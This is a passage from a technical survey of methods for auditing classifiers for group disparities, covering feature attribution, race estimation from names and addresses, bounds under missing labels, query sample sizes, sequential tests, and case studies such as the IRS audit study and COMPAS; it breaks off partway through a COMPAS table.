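Adler and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. On a dataset of 1,000 German borrowers, accuracy changed so erratically that the ranking was almost arbitrary. They got a clearer ranking by measuring consistency, the share of the classifier's original decisions that stay the same after obscuring. In the six-person example, consistency is 67% regardless of who is capable. But it treats changes for and against a group alike, so it doesn't measure disparity either. To measure disparity, an auditor should also report each group's selection rate before and after obscuring.

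The low rank of sex in the rearrest models therefore means only that hiding information about sex reduced their accuracy relatively little. The models could still have rated men and women as high-risk at different rates.

The method also alters features one at a time, so combinations can still reveal the group. Suppose half of each group has a degree and half lives in the city. In group 1, only the graduates live in the city, and in group 2, only the non-graduates do. Each feature already has the same distribution in both groups, so obscuring changes nothing. Yet a classifier that selects city graduates and non-graduates from outside the city would select everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 2, while the measured influence of the group would be zero. Predicting the group from both features together, as Feldman and colleagues propose, would expose the problem, because the balanced error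 rate would be 0.

Changing features separately can also produce unrealistic people, such as a 22-year-old with 15 years of experience. *FlipTest* reduces this risk because it uses optimal transport to match people on all their features at once.

### Dividing the credit among inputs

Many audit reports instead use Shapley values, usually computed with software called SHAP, which divide a prediction among the classifier's inputs. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the features. Standard SHAP gives no credit to a feature that the classifier doesn't take as an input, even if other inputs are strong proxies for it.

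A protected attribute can have low measured importance even when it is an input to the model and predictions differ greatly between groups. *FairLint-DL* (2026), a paper on a tool for debugging neural networks, reports an example from US census data in which race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, but the ratio of favourable predictions between racial groups was 0.56. The paper attributes this disparity to proxies, which is plausible, but the proxies can't be identified from either number.

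*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) discusses dividing the disparity itself among the inputs, which can give an auditor a more useful report. Suppose a hiring score adds two points per year of experience and deducts ten for an employment gap. Men average six years of experience and 10% have gaps, while women average five years and 30% have gaps. Men's average score is four points higher, with two points from experience and two from employment gaps. The employer would then know which two inputs it has to justify.

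The way SHAP divides credit among inputs is harder to interpret when those inputs are correlated. If everyone in one postcode is Black and everyone in another is white, a classifier that uses race and one that uses postcode could make identical decisions about every real applicant, yet SHAP could give all the credit to race in the first and to postcode in the second. When a classifier uses both, SHAP splits the credit between them, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that this can mislead readers about the source of discrimination.

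Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if two features are strongly correlated and equally important, retraining a model on the same data with a different random seed reverses their order in the importance ranking half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They conclude that a SHAP audit for proxies is a coin flip in such cases.

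This overstates the problem for an auditor examining one deployed model. Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP correctly computes the values for each model, so a different ranking after retraining may reflect a real difference between the models. The unstable ranking matters when a company retrains after the audit, or when the auditor studies a stand-in for the deployed model, as in the COMPAS experiment. It is also unclear how different two features must be for their order to be stable. Two of the paper's experiments had the same correlation of 0.9 and the same small difference in importance, but the order flipped 48% of the time in one and never in the other.

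Their remedy is to average each feature's SHAP importance over at least 25 retrained models and report ties between features whose importance can't be distinguished. This requires access to the training process, and the average describes the models that process tends to produce, which may differ from the one in use.

Attributions can also be a poor guide to individual decisions. In the hiring experiment that reset applicants' group features, Barach found that the raw size of the attributions did not identify which decisions the reset changed.

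### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot shows how a classifier's average output changes with one feature. For each value v, the auditor gives everyone that value, leaves their other features alone, and averages the outputs:

(1/n) Σ f(v, oᵢ)

where f is the classifier and oᵢ stands for person i's other features. Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, argue that these plots can hide discrimination.

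A plot of a classifier's average score against one input can hide that input's influence, because opposite effects cancel out. If scores rise with age for men and fall equally fast for women, and the data has equal numbers of each, the plot for age is flat. Separate plots for men and women would reveal the pattern, but only if the auditor thought to draw them. The plots also cover only the classifier's inputs, so they can't show the effect of gender on a classifier that uses a proxy for it instead.

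Hansen and Loftus illustrate this with a simulation of 2,000 job seekers. Experience grew with age, but at different rates for the two genders. The chance of an interview rose with experience, and it also rose with age for one gender but fell with age for the other. Whether someone applied depended on both age and gender, with 23% of one gender applying compared with 63% of the other.

One of their models used only experience. Its plot shows how experience affects the prediction, but not that men and women gained experience at different rates, so an auditor might reasonably see nothing wrong with it. The plot also omits the people who never applied, and a model trained on all the job seekers gave a different curve.

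Hansen and Loftus conclude that their examples call into question any model-agnostic explanation method in a black-box audit, but they tested only partial dependence plots and left SHAP to future work. Their argument also does not apply to every model-agnostic audit. An auditor who knew the applicants' genders could compare the experience-only model's selection rates for men and women without a plot. That comparison would leave out people who didn't apply and would not explain why the rates differed.

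To explain the difference, the auditor needs to know how the features affect one another. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) proposes adding a causal model, a set of equations specifying which features influence others. The auditor changes one feature, uses the equations to update everything it affects, and then queries the classifier.

Their example concerns parental income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S. Leaving out random noise, the equations are

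F = 2P³

S = F − P²

Suppose a model has learned the salary equation exactly, and an auditor raises parental income from 1 to 1.5. If the auditor holds school funding at 2, as in a partial dependence plot, the predicted salary falls by 1.25, which would suggest that the model favours poorer families. But in this invented world, higher parental income increases school funding. Funding would therefore rise to 6.75 and the predicted salary would rise by 3.5, which would suggest that the model favours richer families.

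Both plots describe the model correctly, but the first shows only the direct effect of income, while the second also includes its effect through schools. In the hiring simulation, a similar plot could show gender's effect through experience even if gender were not an input. To draw it, the auditor would need to know how gender affects experience and who decides to apply, and couldn't learn either by querying the classifier. Researchers also dispute whether gender or race can be treated as a cause at all. Two auditors who assume different causal models could draw different plots of the same classifier, and its outputs alone would not show which plot was right.

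## Auditing without complete group labels

Most audits require knowing each person's group, but often nobody has recorded it. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) explain in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that US lenders collect applicants' race for mortgages but generally may not for credit cards, car loans or student loans. This restriction is meant to prevent discrimination, but it also makes discrimination harder to detect. Health plans often lack group data because collecting it is expensive and some people fear that answering will lead to discrimination. Even when a company asks, the answers may be incomplete. In the pymetrics data, for example, Bommasani and colleagues could compare racial groups only among applicants who had reported their race.

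### Estimating race from names and addresses

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. It combines census figures on surnames with figures on where people live, using Bayes' rule:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The auditor calculates the product on the right for each race, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

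Suppose there are only two races, and 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. Four in every 10,000 Black people in the country live in the applicant's neighbourhood, compared with one in every 10,000 white people. Multiplying each group's surname share by its neighbourhood rate gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.6/2.2, or 73%, compared with 40% based on the surname alone.

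The formula assumes that surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race. This assumption can fail if, for example, Vietnamese and Indian families, whom the census counts as Asian, tend to live in different areas.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in a case against the car lender Ally, which led to a $98 million settlement. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) reports that Treasury analysts have used an extended version to estimate which racial groups claim the tax deduction for mortgage interest. The Ally case was controversial, partly because studies had found that BISG seemed to exaggerate disparities, for reasons that *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains.

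### Turning probabilities into a disparity

The usual approach is to assign people to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a threshold, such as 50% or 80%, and to leave out everyone else. Chen and colleagues call this the thresholded estimator. They propose a weighted estimator, which counts each person in every group in proportion to their probability of belonging to it. If someone has a 70% chance of belonging to group A and a 30% chance of belonging to group B, their loan approval counts as 0.7 of an approval for group A and 0.3 for group B.

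Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in a rich neighbourhood, 70 from group A and 30 from group B, and 100 in a poor one, where the numbers are reversed. The auditor knows these proportions but not which group each applicant belongs to. The table shows the gap in approval rates, in percentage points, under three lending policies. Chen and colleagues devised the first two, and the third is the second with the groups' approval rates swapped.

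| Policy | Approved in rich area (A, B) | Approved in poor area (A, B) | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides by area alone | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favours B within each area | 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Favours A within each area | 80%, 70% | 30%, 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 |

With a 50% threshold, the auditor assigns everyone in the rich area to group A and everyone in the poor area to group B. The thresholded estimator therefore measures the gap between the areas, which is larger than the gap between the groups in all three cases.

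The weighted estimator is correct under the first policy, because race makes no difference to approval within an area. Otherwise its error depends on how the lender treats neighbours from different groups. For two groups,

weighted gap = true gap − average of p(1 − p)d / (share of A × share of B)

where p is the probability that a person belongs to group A, and d is the difference in approval rates between A and B among people with the same surname and address information. Under the third policy, p(1 − p) is 0.21 in both areas, d is 0.10, and each group makes up half the applicants, so the estimate is 8.4 points too low. The weighted estimator thus understates the disparity when a lender favours group A over its neighbours in group B, which is the kind of treatment an auditor would most want to detect.

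Chen and colleagues compared the estimators on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included self-reported race. The data had no surnames, so they estimated race from the census tract alone. The thresholded estimator overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while the weighted estimator understated them. Most applicants lived in tracts where lenders approved white people more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

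Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% generally worsened the overstatement and increased the share of people left out from 6.5% to 63%. But a low threshold is not reliably better. The 50% threshold did better here because two opposing errors partly cancelled out, and an auditor without the true labels can't tell whether that has happened.

An auditor could avoid the weighted estimator's error by adding all the classifier's inputs to the variables used to estimate race, because the classifier's decisions can't differ by race among people with identical inputs. But data linking those inputs to race are hard to find. The census, for example, doesn't record credit scores.

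### What the data can rule out

The thresholded and weighted estimators each give a single number, even though the data are usually consistent with many disparities. Kallus and colleagues calculate the full range of these disparities. They assume that the auditor has one dataset with decisions and proxies, such as surnames and addresses, and another with proxies and race, but can't link individuals across the two.

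Under the policy that favours group B, the lender approved 73 of 100 applicants in the rich area. Of those applicants, 70 belong to group A and 30 to group B, so group A received between 43 and 70 of the approvals. In the poor area, group A could have received from none to all of the 27 approvals. In total, group A received between 43 and 97 of the 100 approvals, and group B received the rest. Since each group has 100 applicants, group A's approval rate minus group B's is between −14 and +94 percentage points.

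The same reasoning works for any set of people with the same proxy values. If a share p belongs to group A and the lender approves a share q, the share who both belong to A and get approved lies between

max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q)

Proxies that better predict either the group or the decision would narrow this range, but collecting more applications of the same kind would not. For example, if the lender decides by area alone, the auditor knows that it approved everyone in the rich area and nobody in the poor one, so the gap must be 40 points.

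Kallus and colleagues tested the method on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies for race. The resulting ranges included both the true disparities and zero, so an auditor could not have told which group was better off.

They got more informative results for an algorithm that recommends high or low doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Some genetic variants predict both a patient's race and the right dose well. Using these variants, they could show that among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to recommend one for Asian patients than for others. They still couldn't tell whether it did better for white or Black patients.

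### Racial disparities in US tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record taxpayers' race or use it to select returns for audit. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) still found a large gap in audit rates between Black taxpayers and other taxpayers. The study used about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the 2014 tax year, and estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their first name, surname and census block group.

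The bounds of Kallus and colleagues were too wide here to show even which group faced more audits. Elzayn and colleagues therefore made extra assumptions to get a narrower range. One end is the weighted estimate. The other comes from a regression of audits on the probability of being Black, which estimates the difference in audit rates between a probability of 0 and a probability of 1. The true gap lies between these estimates if two conditions hold on average:

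- Among taxpayers with the same estimated probability, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often.
- Among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS audits those with higher estimated probabilities more often.

For example, suppose two areas of equal size are 80% and 20% Black. The tax agency audits 10% of Black taxpayers and 6% of others in the first area, and 8% and 4% in the second. The true gap in audit rates is 5.2 percentage points, the weighted estimate is 2.6, and the regression estimate is 7.3. Without the extra assumptions, the gap could be anywhere from −14 to +14 points.

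The researchers checked both assumptions by matching some of the tax records to self-reported race in other government data, and the results supported them. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a difference of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. The audit rate for the whole population was 0.54%.

Among taxpayers who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low-income workers, the IRS was 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to audit Black claimants as other claimants. So although Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often and its claimants face more audits, this does not fully explain the gap. Differences in the total amount of underreported tax did not explain it either. When the researchers divided claimants into ten bands by that amount, Black claimants had higher audit rates in every band.

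Ordinary audits reveal errors only on the returns the IRS chose to examine, so the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. Among EITC claimants, Black taxpayers had higher audit rates than others when the researchers selected for overclaimed refundable credits, which the IRS says is the aim of its main EITC audit programme, but lower rates when they selected for the most underreported tax of any kind.

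The claimants who underreported most tended to have hidden business income, and they were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants' returns more often seemed to break the rules on claiming children, and a search for overclaimed credits detects those violations. Selecting returns for total underreporting would find more unpaid tax with the same number of EITC audits, but each audit would cost more. This explanation is less certain than the disparity itself, because the details of the IRS's algorithm are confidential and the researchers simulated their own versions.

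The findings became public in 2023. That May, IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel told the chair of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's own initial findings also suggested higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. In September he said the IRS would substantially reduce the number of mail audits focused on the EITC and certain other credits.

### Using only population statistics

Sometimes an auditor has no individual records. For instance, a health insurer might publish how many people in each state its classifier labels as at risk of diabetes, while the government publishes how many people in each state have the disease. Sabato and Yom-Tov (2026), in *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics*, show what an auditor can learn from such figures.

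In their example, two regions have equal populations. In the left region, 30% of people are truly positive and the classifier labels 50% positive. In the right region, both figures are 70%. If the classifier satisfies equalized odds, it has the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f in both regions, so

0.3t + 0.7f = 0.5

0.7t + 0.3f = 0.7

The only solution is t = 0.85 and f = 0.35, so the classifier is wrong about 25% of people. It could be wrong about as few as 10%, but only if it mislabelled two-sevenths of the true negatives in the left region and nobody in the right region. An insurer with these figures could not truthfully claim both equalized odds and 90% accuracy.

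Sabato and Yom-Tov define unfairness as the smallest share of the population whose treatment departs from some common baseline. In the version with 10% error, suppose the baseline is the right region's treatment, which has no errors. Two-sevenths of the actual negatives in the left region are treated differently from this baseline. Those negatives make up 35% of the population, so the unfairness is 10%. An auditor can also choose how to weight unfairness and error, and the method finds the smallest weighted total that fits the published figures.

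Some figures rule out equalized odds. If the classifier labelled 10% of the left region and 90% of the right region positive, with the same true rates as before, equalized odds would require a true positive rate of 150%, which is impossible. The auditor would therefore know that error rates differed between the regions without seeing individual decisions.

The method still requires rates for each group, so it can't help an auditor who has no information about race. The true rates must also describe the people the classifier assessed. A state's rates may not describe an insurer's customers, for example, because the customers may be healthier than the state's population. Sabato and Yom-Tov warn that the bounds can be very loose when nearly everyone belongs to one of two groups. *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification* (Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov, 2022) extends the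 approach to classifiers with more than two labels, but for these it can only give a range for the smallest weighted total.

### When some people don't answer

Asking people for their race or sex avoids the errors of inferring them, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose a classifier selects 100 of 200 applicants from group A and 80 of 200 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.80. In group A, half of the selected applicants and half of the rejected applicants state their group. The table shows how the measured ratio depends on who answers in group B.

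| Selected B applicants who answer | Rejected B applicants who answer | B's measured selection rate | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 0.80 |
| 80% | 50% | 52% | 1.03 |
| 50% | 80% | 29% | 0.59 |

A low response rate does no harm in the first row, because whether people respond is unrelated to the decision. An employer can easily create the pattern in the second row by asking new hires again for missing information. Asking every applicant at the same stage, before any decision, would be better, but it would not remove the problem entirely, because people who decline to answer may have different qualifications from those who answer.

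Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, points out that the amount of missing data can differ between groups. Tomar hid labels from methods for repairing classifiers but kept them for measuring disparities, so the experiment doesn't show how much non-response distorts an audit.

A report should state how many people have no recorded group and how many of them the classifier selected, so that readers can work out the range of possible results. In a hypothetical audit, the classifier selected 100 of 200 applicants known to be in group A and 30 of 100 known to be in group B. It also selected 30 of 60 applicants who belong to one of the two groups but didn't say which. If all the selected unknowns belong to A and all the rejected ones to B, the selection rates are 57% for A and 23% for B, and B's rate is 0.41 times A's. In the opposite case,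 the rates are 43% for A and 46% for B, and the ratio is 1.06. Reporting only the ratio of 0.60 among people who answered would be misleading.

These extremes are unlikely, and an auditor may have good reasons to prefer a narrower range, as Elzayn and colleagues did. The report should then state the assumptions behind that range and any evidence for them, such as self-reported labels for a sample of the people who didn't answer. If the auditor inferred the missing labels, the report should also name the estimator. If the estimator uses a threshold, the report should state how many people it left out and how the disparity changes at other thresholds.

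## What a limited number of queries can establish

Even with complete group labels, an auditor usually sees only a sample of the decisions a classifier could make. Queries can be expensive, and companies may limit how many an outsider can send, so auditors need to know what they can conclude from a given number of queries.

### How many queries a gap needs

Suppose an auditor draws n₁ people at random from one group and n₂ from another, and the classifier selects shares s₁ and s₂ of them. The variance of each estimated selection rate is s(1 − s)/n. The two samples are independent, so their variances add up, and the margin of error for the demographic parity gap, at 95% confidence, is

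1.96 × √[s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + s₂(1 − s₂)/n₂]

Unlike the z-test, this formula doesn't assume the two groups have the same rate. If both rates are near 50%, 400 queries per group give a margin of 1.96 × √(0.5/400), or about ±7 percentage points. A margin of ±2 points requires 0.5 × (1.96/0.02)² queries, or about 4,800 per group. Halving the margin always takes four times as many queries.

Small subgroups require much larger random samples. If a subgroup is 1% of the population, an auditor who samples at random needs about 480,000 people to get 4,800 of its members. Comparing the subgroup with everyone else in the sample would roughly halve the required sample, because the rate for everyone else would have almost no sampling error. An auditor who already has group labels can draw 4,800 people directly from each group, if the records contain that many.

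Estimating error rates takes still more data. If 40% of a group is capable, an auditor needs 12,000 members with known outcomes to estimate the group's true positive rate this precisely.

Audits often have few cases in each subgroup. *KAISEN* (2026) audits clinical risk models across 78 subgroups with a median size of 308 patients. The smallest subgroup, uninsured Black patients, has 30. When selection rates are near 50%, the difference between two groups of 308 has a 95% margin of error of about ±8 percentage points. For two groups of 30, the margin is about ±25 points.

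*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that in some subgroups no result could be conclusive. If a classifier rejects 90% of all applicants, it would reject all 28 members of a subgroup by chance about 5.2% of the time, so even that result would fall just short of significance at the 5% level.

### Showing that a gap is small

With 400 queries per group, a significance test would miss a true gap of five percentage points about 70% of the time, so finding no significant disparity is weak evidence of parity. Collecting more data doesn't make significance a good test of parity, because with enough queries even a trivial gap becomes significant.

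An audit is more useful if the auditor sets a tolerance, the largest acceptable gap, in advance. In equivalence testing, which *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) applies to prices, a model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the gap is within the tolerance. With a 90% interval, a model whose gap equals or exceeds the tolerance has at most a 5% chance of passing.

With 400 queries per group, that interval extends 5.8 points on either side of the estimate, so a model could not pass a five-point tolerance even if the auditor observed no gap. This table shows how many queries would give an 80% chance of reaching the right verdict when selection rates are near 50%.

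| True gap | Right verdict with a five-point tolerance | Queries per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | Within tolerance | 1,700 |
| 2 points | Within tolerance | 3,400 |
| 4 points | Within tolerance | 31,000 |
| 6 points | Exceeds tolerance | 31,000 |
| 10 points | Exceeds tolerance | 1,200 |

When an audit's result is close to the limit, even differences in how the computer does arithmetic can change the verdict. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compared audits of the same models under different numerical settings. Of the 17 pass-fail verdicts where the confidence interval contained the five-point limit, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did.

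The auditor must also decide which verdict to presume. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, compare this choice to the burden of proof in law. If the auditor presumes compliance, the company has no incentive to supply data that might prove a violation. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, as in equivalence testing, the company must supply enough evidence to pass.

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, presume compliance and declare a violation only if a lower bound on the disparity exceeds the tolerance. In the COMPAS data, their lower bound for the precision gap between African American and white defendants is 2.51 points with 90% confidence, compared with Cherian and Candès's 1.87. This exceeds a tolerance of one point but not one of three points. The gap could still be larger than three points, because a lower bound doesn't limit how large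 it might be. The bound of 2.51 is also probably too high, because the calculation treats the rate for white defendants as exact when it is an estimate from the same dataset.

More sensitive tests have also been proposed for early warnings. In a simulation with 26 groups, half of them well over the tolerance, the most sensitive test detected 58% of the violations, compared with 19% for the formal test. But when every group was exactly at the tolerance, the most sensitive test raised at least one false alarm in 90% of audits, compared with 5% for the formal test. An alert from such a test is therefore a reason to collect more data but does not establish a violation.

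### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Fixing the number of queries in advance can waste queries, since a 20-point gap becomes obvious long before the 4,800th. But an auditor can't simply run an ordinary significance test after each batch and stop at the first significant result. With ten evenly spaced tests at the 5% level, a classifier with no disparity would fail at least one about 19% of the time.

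Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this problem with an imaginary gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the classifier is unfair. In each round, the auditor observes one decision from each group, counting 1 for a selection and 0 for a rejection, and multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(Y_A − Y_B)

The gambler chooses λ, the size and direction of the bet, before seeing the decisions. If the groups have equal selection rates, the multiplier averages 1, so no strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality implies that the stake then has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. The auditor can therefore check the stake after every round and report a disparity if it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

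Suppose λ is always 0.2 and the classifier selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B. The stake is multiplied by 1.2 if the classifier selects only the applicant from A, multiplied by 0.8 if it selects only the applicant from B, and unchanged otherwise. In 100 typical rounds, the first result occurs 35 times and the second 15 times, so the stake reaches 1.2³⁵ × 0.8¹⁵, or 20.8, just enough to stop. If both rates were 50%, each result would occur about 25 times, and the stake would fall to 0.36.

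In the actual method, λ starts at zero and adapts to earlier results. Small gaps still take many rounds to detect. With selection rates of 50% and 45%, even the best fixed bet would typically need about 1,200. To allow for a tolerance, the auditor runs two gambles, one for each direction of the difference, and subtracts the tolerance from the difference in each bet. The auditor stops when either stake reaches 40.

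In experiments on credit, census and insurance data, betting usually detected disparities sooner than repeated significance tests that corrected for the number of tests. However, the auditor can't conclude that the classifier is fair just because the stake never reaches 20.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes an audit that can also end with a finding of compliance. After each query, the auditor compares two explanations of the data, the best one with a gap above the tolerance and the best one with a gap within it. The audit reports a violation if the first makes the data at least 16 times as likely as the second does, and compliance if the second makes the data at least 4.75 times as likely as the first does. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, or before the cases run out, the result is inconclusive.

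The experiments used models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, with a tolerance of five points between men and women. The auditor saw the decisions, the predicted probabilities, or the logits, which are the raw outputs that the model converts into probabilities. The table gives the average number of queries over 20 runs.

| Data and measure | True gap | Decisions | Probabilities | Logits |
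|---|---|---|---|---|
| California survey, selection rate | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult census data, selection rate | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| California survey, true positive rate | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329 (often inconclusive) |
| Adult census data, true positive rate | 7.5 points | 2,751 (often inconclusive) | 2,757 (often inconclusive) | 2,512 (often inconclusive) |

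The audits in the first two rows need fewer queries, but they test for a gap in average probabilities or logits, and two groups can have different averages but the same selection rate.

Stopping early also made the audits less reliable. In the first row, a quarter of the decision-only runs were inconclusive, while a fixed audit of 4,000 queries was right every time. In the last row, the decision-only audit reached the right verdict in only 20% of runs. The fixed audit was right in all of them, but the comparison is unfair because the fixed audit used all 3,362 relevant cases in the test data, and those cases defined the right answer. A more serious weakness is that the stopping thresholds, unlike the betting method, don't guarantee any particular error rate.

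### Choosing which queries to send

An active audit saves queries by choosing the most informative ones. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, developed a method for language models that classify text:

1. Query the classifier on a small initial sample from each group.
2. Train two small language models to imitate its answers so far, one with the largest possible disparity and one with the smallest.
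3. Query the classifier on the texts where the two imitations disagree most.
4. Repeat until the range between their disparities is narrow enough, and report its midpoint.

The method measures the gap between groups in AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. This compares how well the classifier ranks people within each group, not how often it selects them. The researchers counted the queries needed to bring the average error below a target, and compared their method with random sampling from each group.

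| Classifier | Target error | Active audit | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech detector | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, inferring occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, inferring occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The active method saved the most queries on a detector that the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased, with an AUC gap of about 0.14. GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, is a more realistic test. Its gap was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could leave an auditor unsure whether there was any gap. For the first 100 to 120 queries, the active method did worse than random sampling.

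The researchers knew the true gap, so they could see when the error was small enough. A real auditor would have to rely on the range between the two imitations' gaps. For the hate-speech detector, that range contained the true gap more than 95% of the time, but it did so less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which the small models imitated less well. The auditor also needs a large pool of texts with known groups and true labels, and enough computing power to retrain the imitations repeatedly. For an auditor who can make thousands of queries, random sampling is simpler and its margin of error is easier to defend.

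### When the model changes

An audit's result applies to the version of the model the auditor queried, and companies update their models often. To check whether the result still holds, the auditor can run both versions on the same cases. If an update changes 1% of decisions in each group, the gap between the groups can move by at most two points. A gap of at most three points before the update would therefore still be within a five-point tolerance.

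*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies what an auditor can conclude before seeing a company's updated model. The company says what kind of model it will use next, such as a random forest, and the auditor searches that class for models with the same demographic parity gap as the current one. Ajarra and Basu call these models the prospect class. Switching to one of them preserves the audit's conclusion about the gap but could change error rates or decisions for particular people.

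A class is weakly auditable if an auditor can use a limited number of cases to find one such model and estimate its gap to any desired accuracy. It is strongly auditable if the auditor can identify all such models. Every finite class is auditable in both senses. For infinite classes, auditability depends on how flexible the models are.

The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that models in the class can label in every possible way. It is three for straight lines that divide a plane, because lines can produce all eight labellings of three suitably placed points. Ajarra and Basu define a smaller measure, the SP dimension, which counts labellings that treat the two groups equivalently as one. In their example, this leaves five of the eight. They prove that a class is weakly auditable exactly when its SP dimension is finite, and that the number of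 cases required grows roughly in proportion to that dimension.

Model classes with infinite VC dimension are not auditable in either sense. No matter how many cases the auditor examines, such a class can contain models that agree on all of them but have very different gaps among everyone else. The paper notes that models used in practice have finite VC dimension, but a large neural network could still require an impractical number of cases.

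These limits apply to conclusions about a whole class of possible updates. Once the new model exists, the auditor can query it directly, and the 4,800 queries per group are enough for a two-point margin, however complex the model is.

An auditor who expects frequent updates can also keep a betting test running. Chugg and colleagues prove that the test's limit on false alarms still holds when the model or the population changes. The test will eventually detect a gap that opens and persists, but it may miss a temporary one.

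### Relying on inputs and outputs alone

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should at minimum be able to query a model. The same training data can produce models that behave very differently, so inspecting the data can't establish what the final model does. Queries test the final model directly and reveal fewer trade secrets than sharing its code would. Auditors can also run them before the company deploys the model. In an earlier draft, Cen and Alur compare querying a model to crash-testing a car without inspecting every part.

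An experiment by Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), reported in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, gives this view some support. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with different demographic parity gaps, then trained neural networks to estimate the gaps from 4 to 100 queries, with varying access to the classifiers' internal layers. More queries and larger networks improved the estimates more than deeper access did. However, the classifiers had only five input features, and the networks learned from over a thousand classifiers with known gaps, which a real auditor would not have.

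The answers a system gives to an auditor may differ from the decisions it makes about real people. Queries also can't reveal the developer's intentions, whether the company followed good practice, or the information a rejected applicant may need to challenge a decision. Cen and Alur acknowledge an objection from Casper and colleagues that queries make it hard to study a system's components separately or to suggest remedies. Other evidence can fill some of these gaps:

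| Evidence | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Decision records | Who actually applied, and how often staff overrode the classifier |
| Version history | Which model made each decision, and when it changed |
| Training data | Whether a group has few examples or unreliable outcome labels |
| Design documents | Which features the system uses, and how its stages fit together |
| Weights and code | How a particular feature changes the score |

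*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers often have only query access, while internal teams may have full access to the model and its training. But outsiders and users may see real-world behaviour that the company's own tests miss.

Decision records and more queries are usually more useful than access to the weights for determining whether a particular model's gap exceeds a tolerance. With a large enough sample of real applications, an auditor can answer that question without knowing how the model works.

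When a subgroup is too small to test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends relying instead on evidence about the decision process, such as the features the classifier uses and the company's documented practices. For example, if only three blind people have applied for a job, no statistical test could reliably measure how the classifier treats them. But if the design documents show that it rejects everyone without a driving licence, the auditor knows that it will reject blind applicants.

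## Audits of deployed systems

Outsiders who audit a classifier in use usually depend on records that a public body has to release or a company agrees to share, and those records limit which disparities they can measure. This was true of the audits of COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use; the hiring vendor pymetrics; and a model that the Swedish Social Insurance Agency used to pick benefit claims for investigation.

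### COMPAS

Northpointe (now equivant) sells COMPAS as an estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. According to ProPublica's 2016 investigation *Machine Bias*, the score draws on 137 questions, none of them about race, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Northpointe told the reporters that the formula included education and employment but kept the exact calculations secret, so the reporters could audit only the results.

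They used Florida's public-records law to get two years of scores from the sheriff of Broward County. They then matched the defendants to court records by name and date of birth, and checked who went back to jail on a new charge within two years. They treated a score of 5 or more out of 10, which Northpointe labels medium or high risk, as a prediction of reoffending. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) give these rates:

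| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
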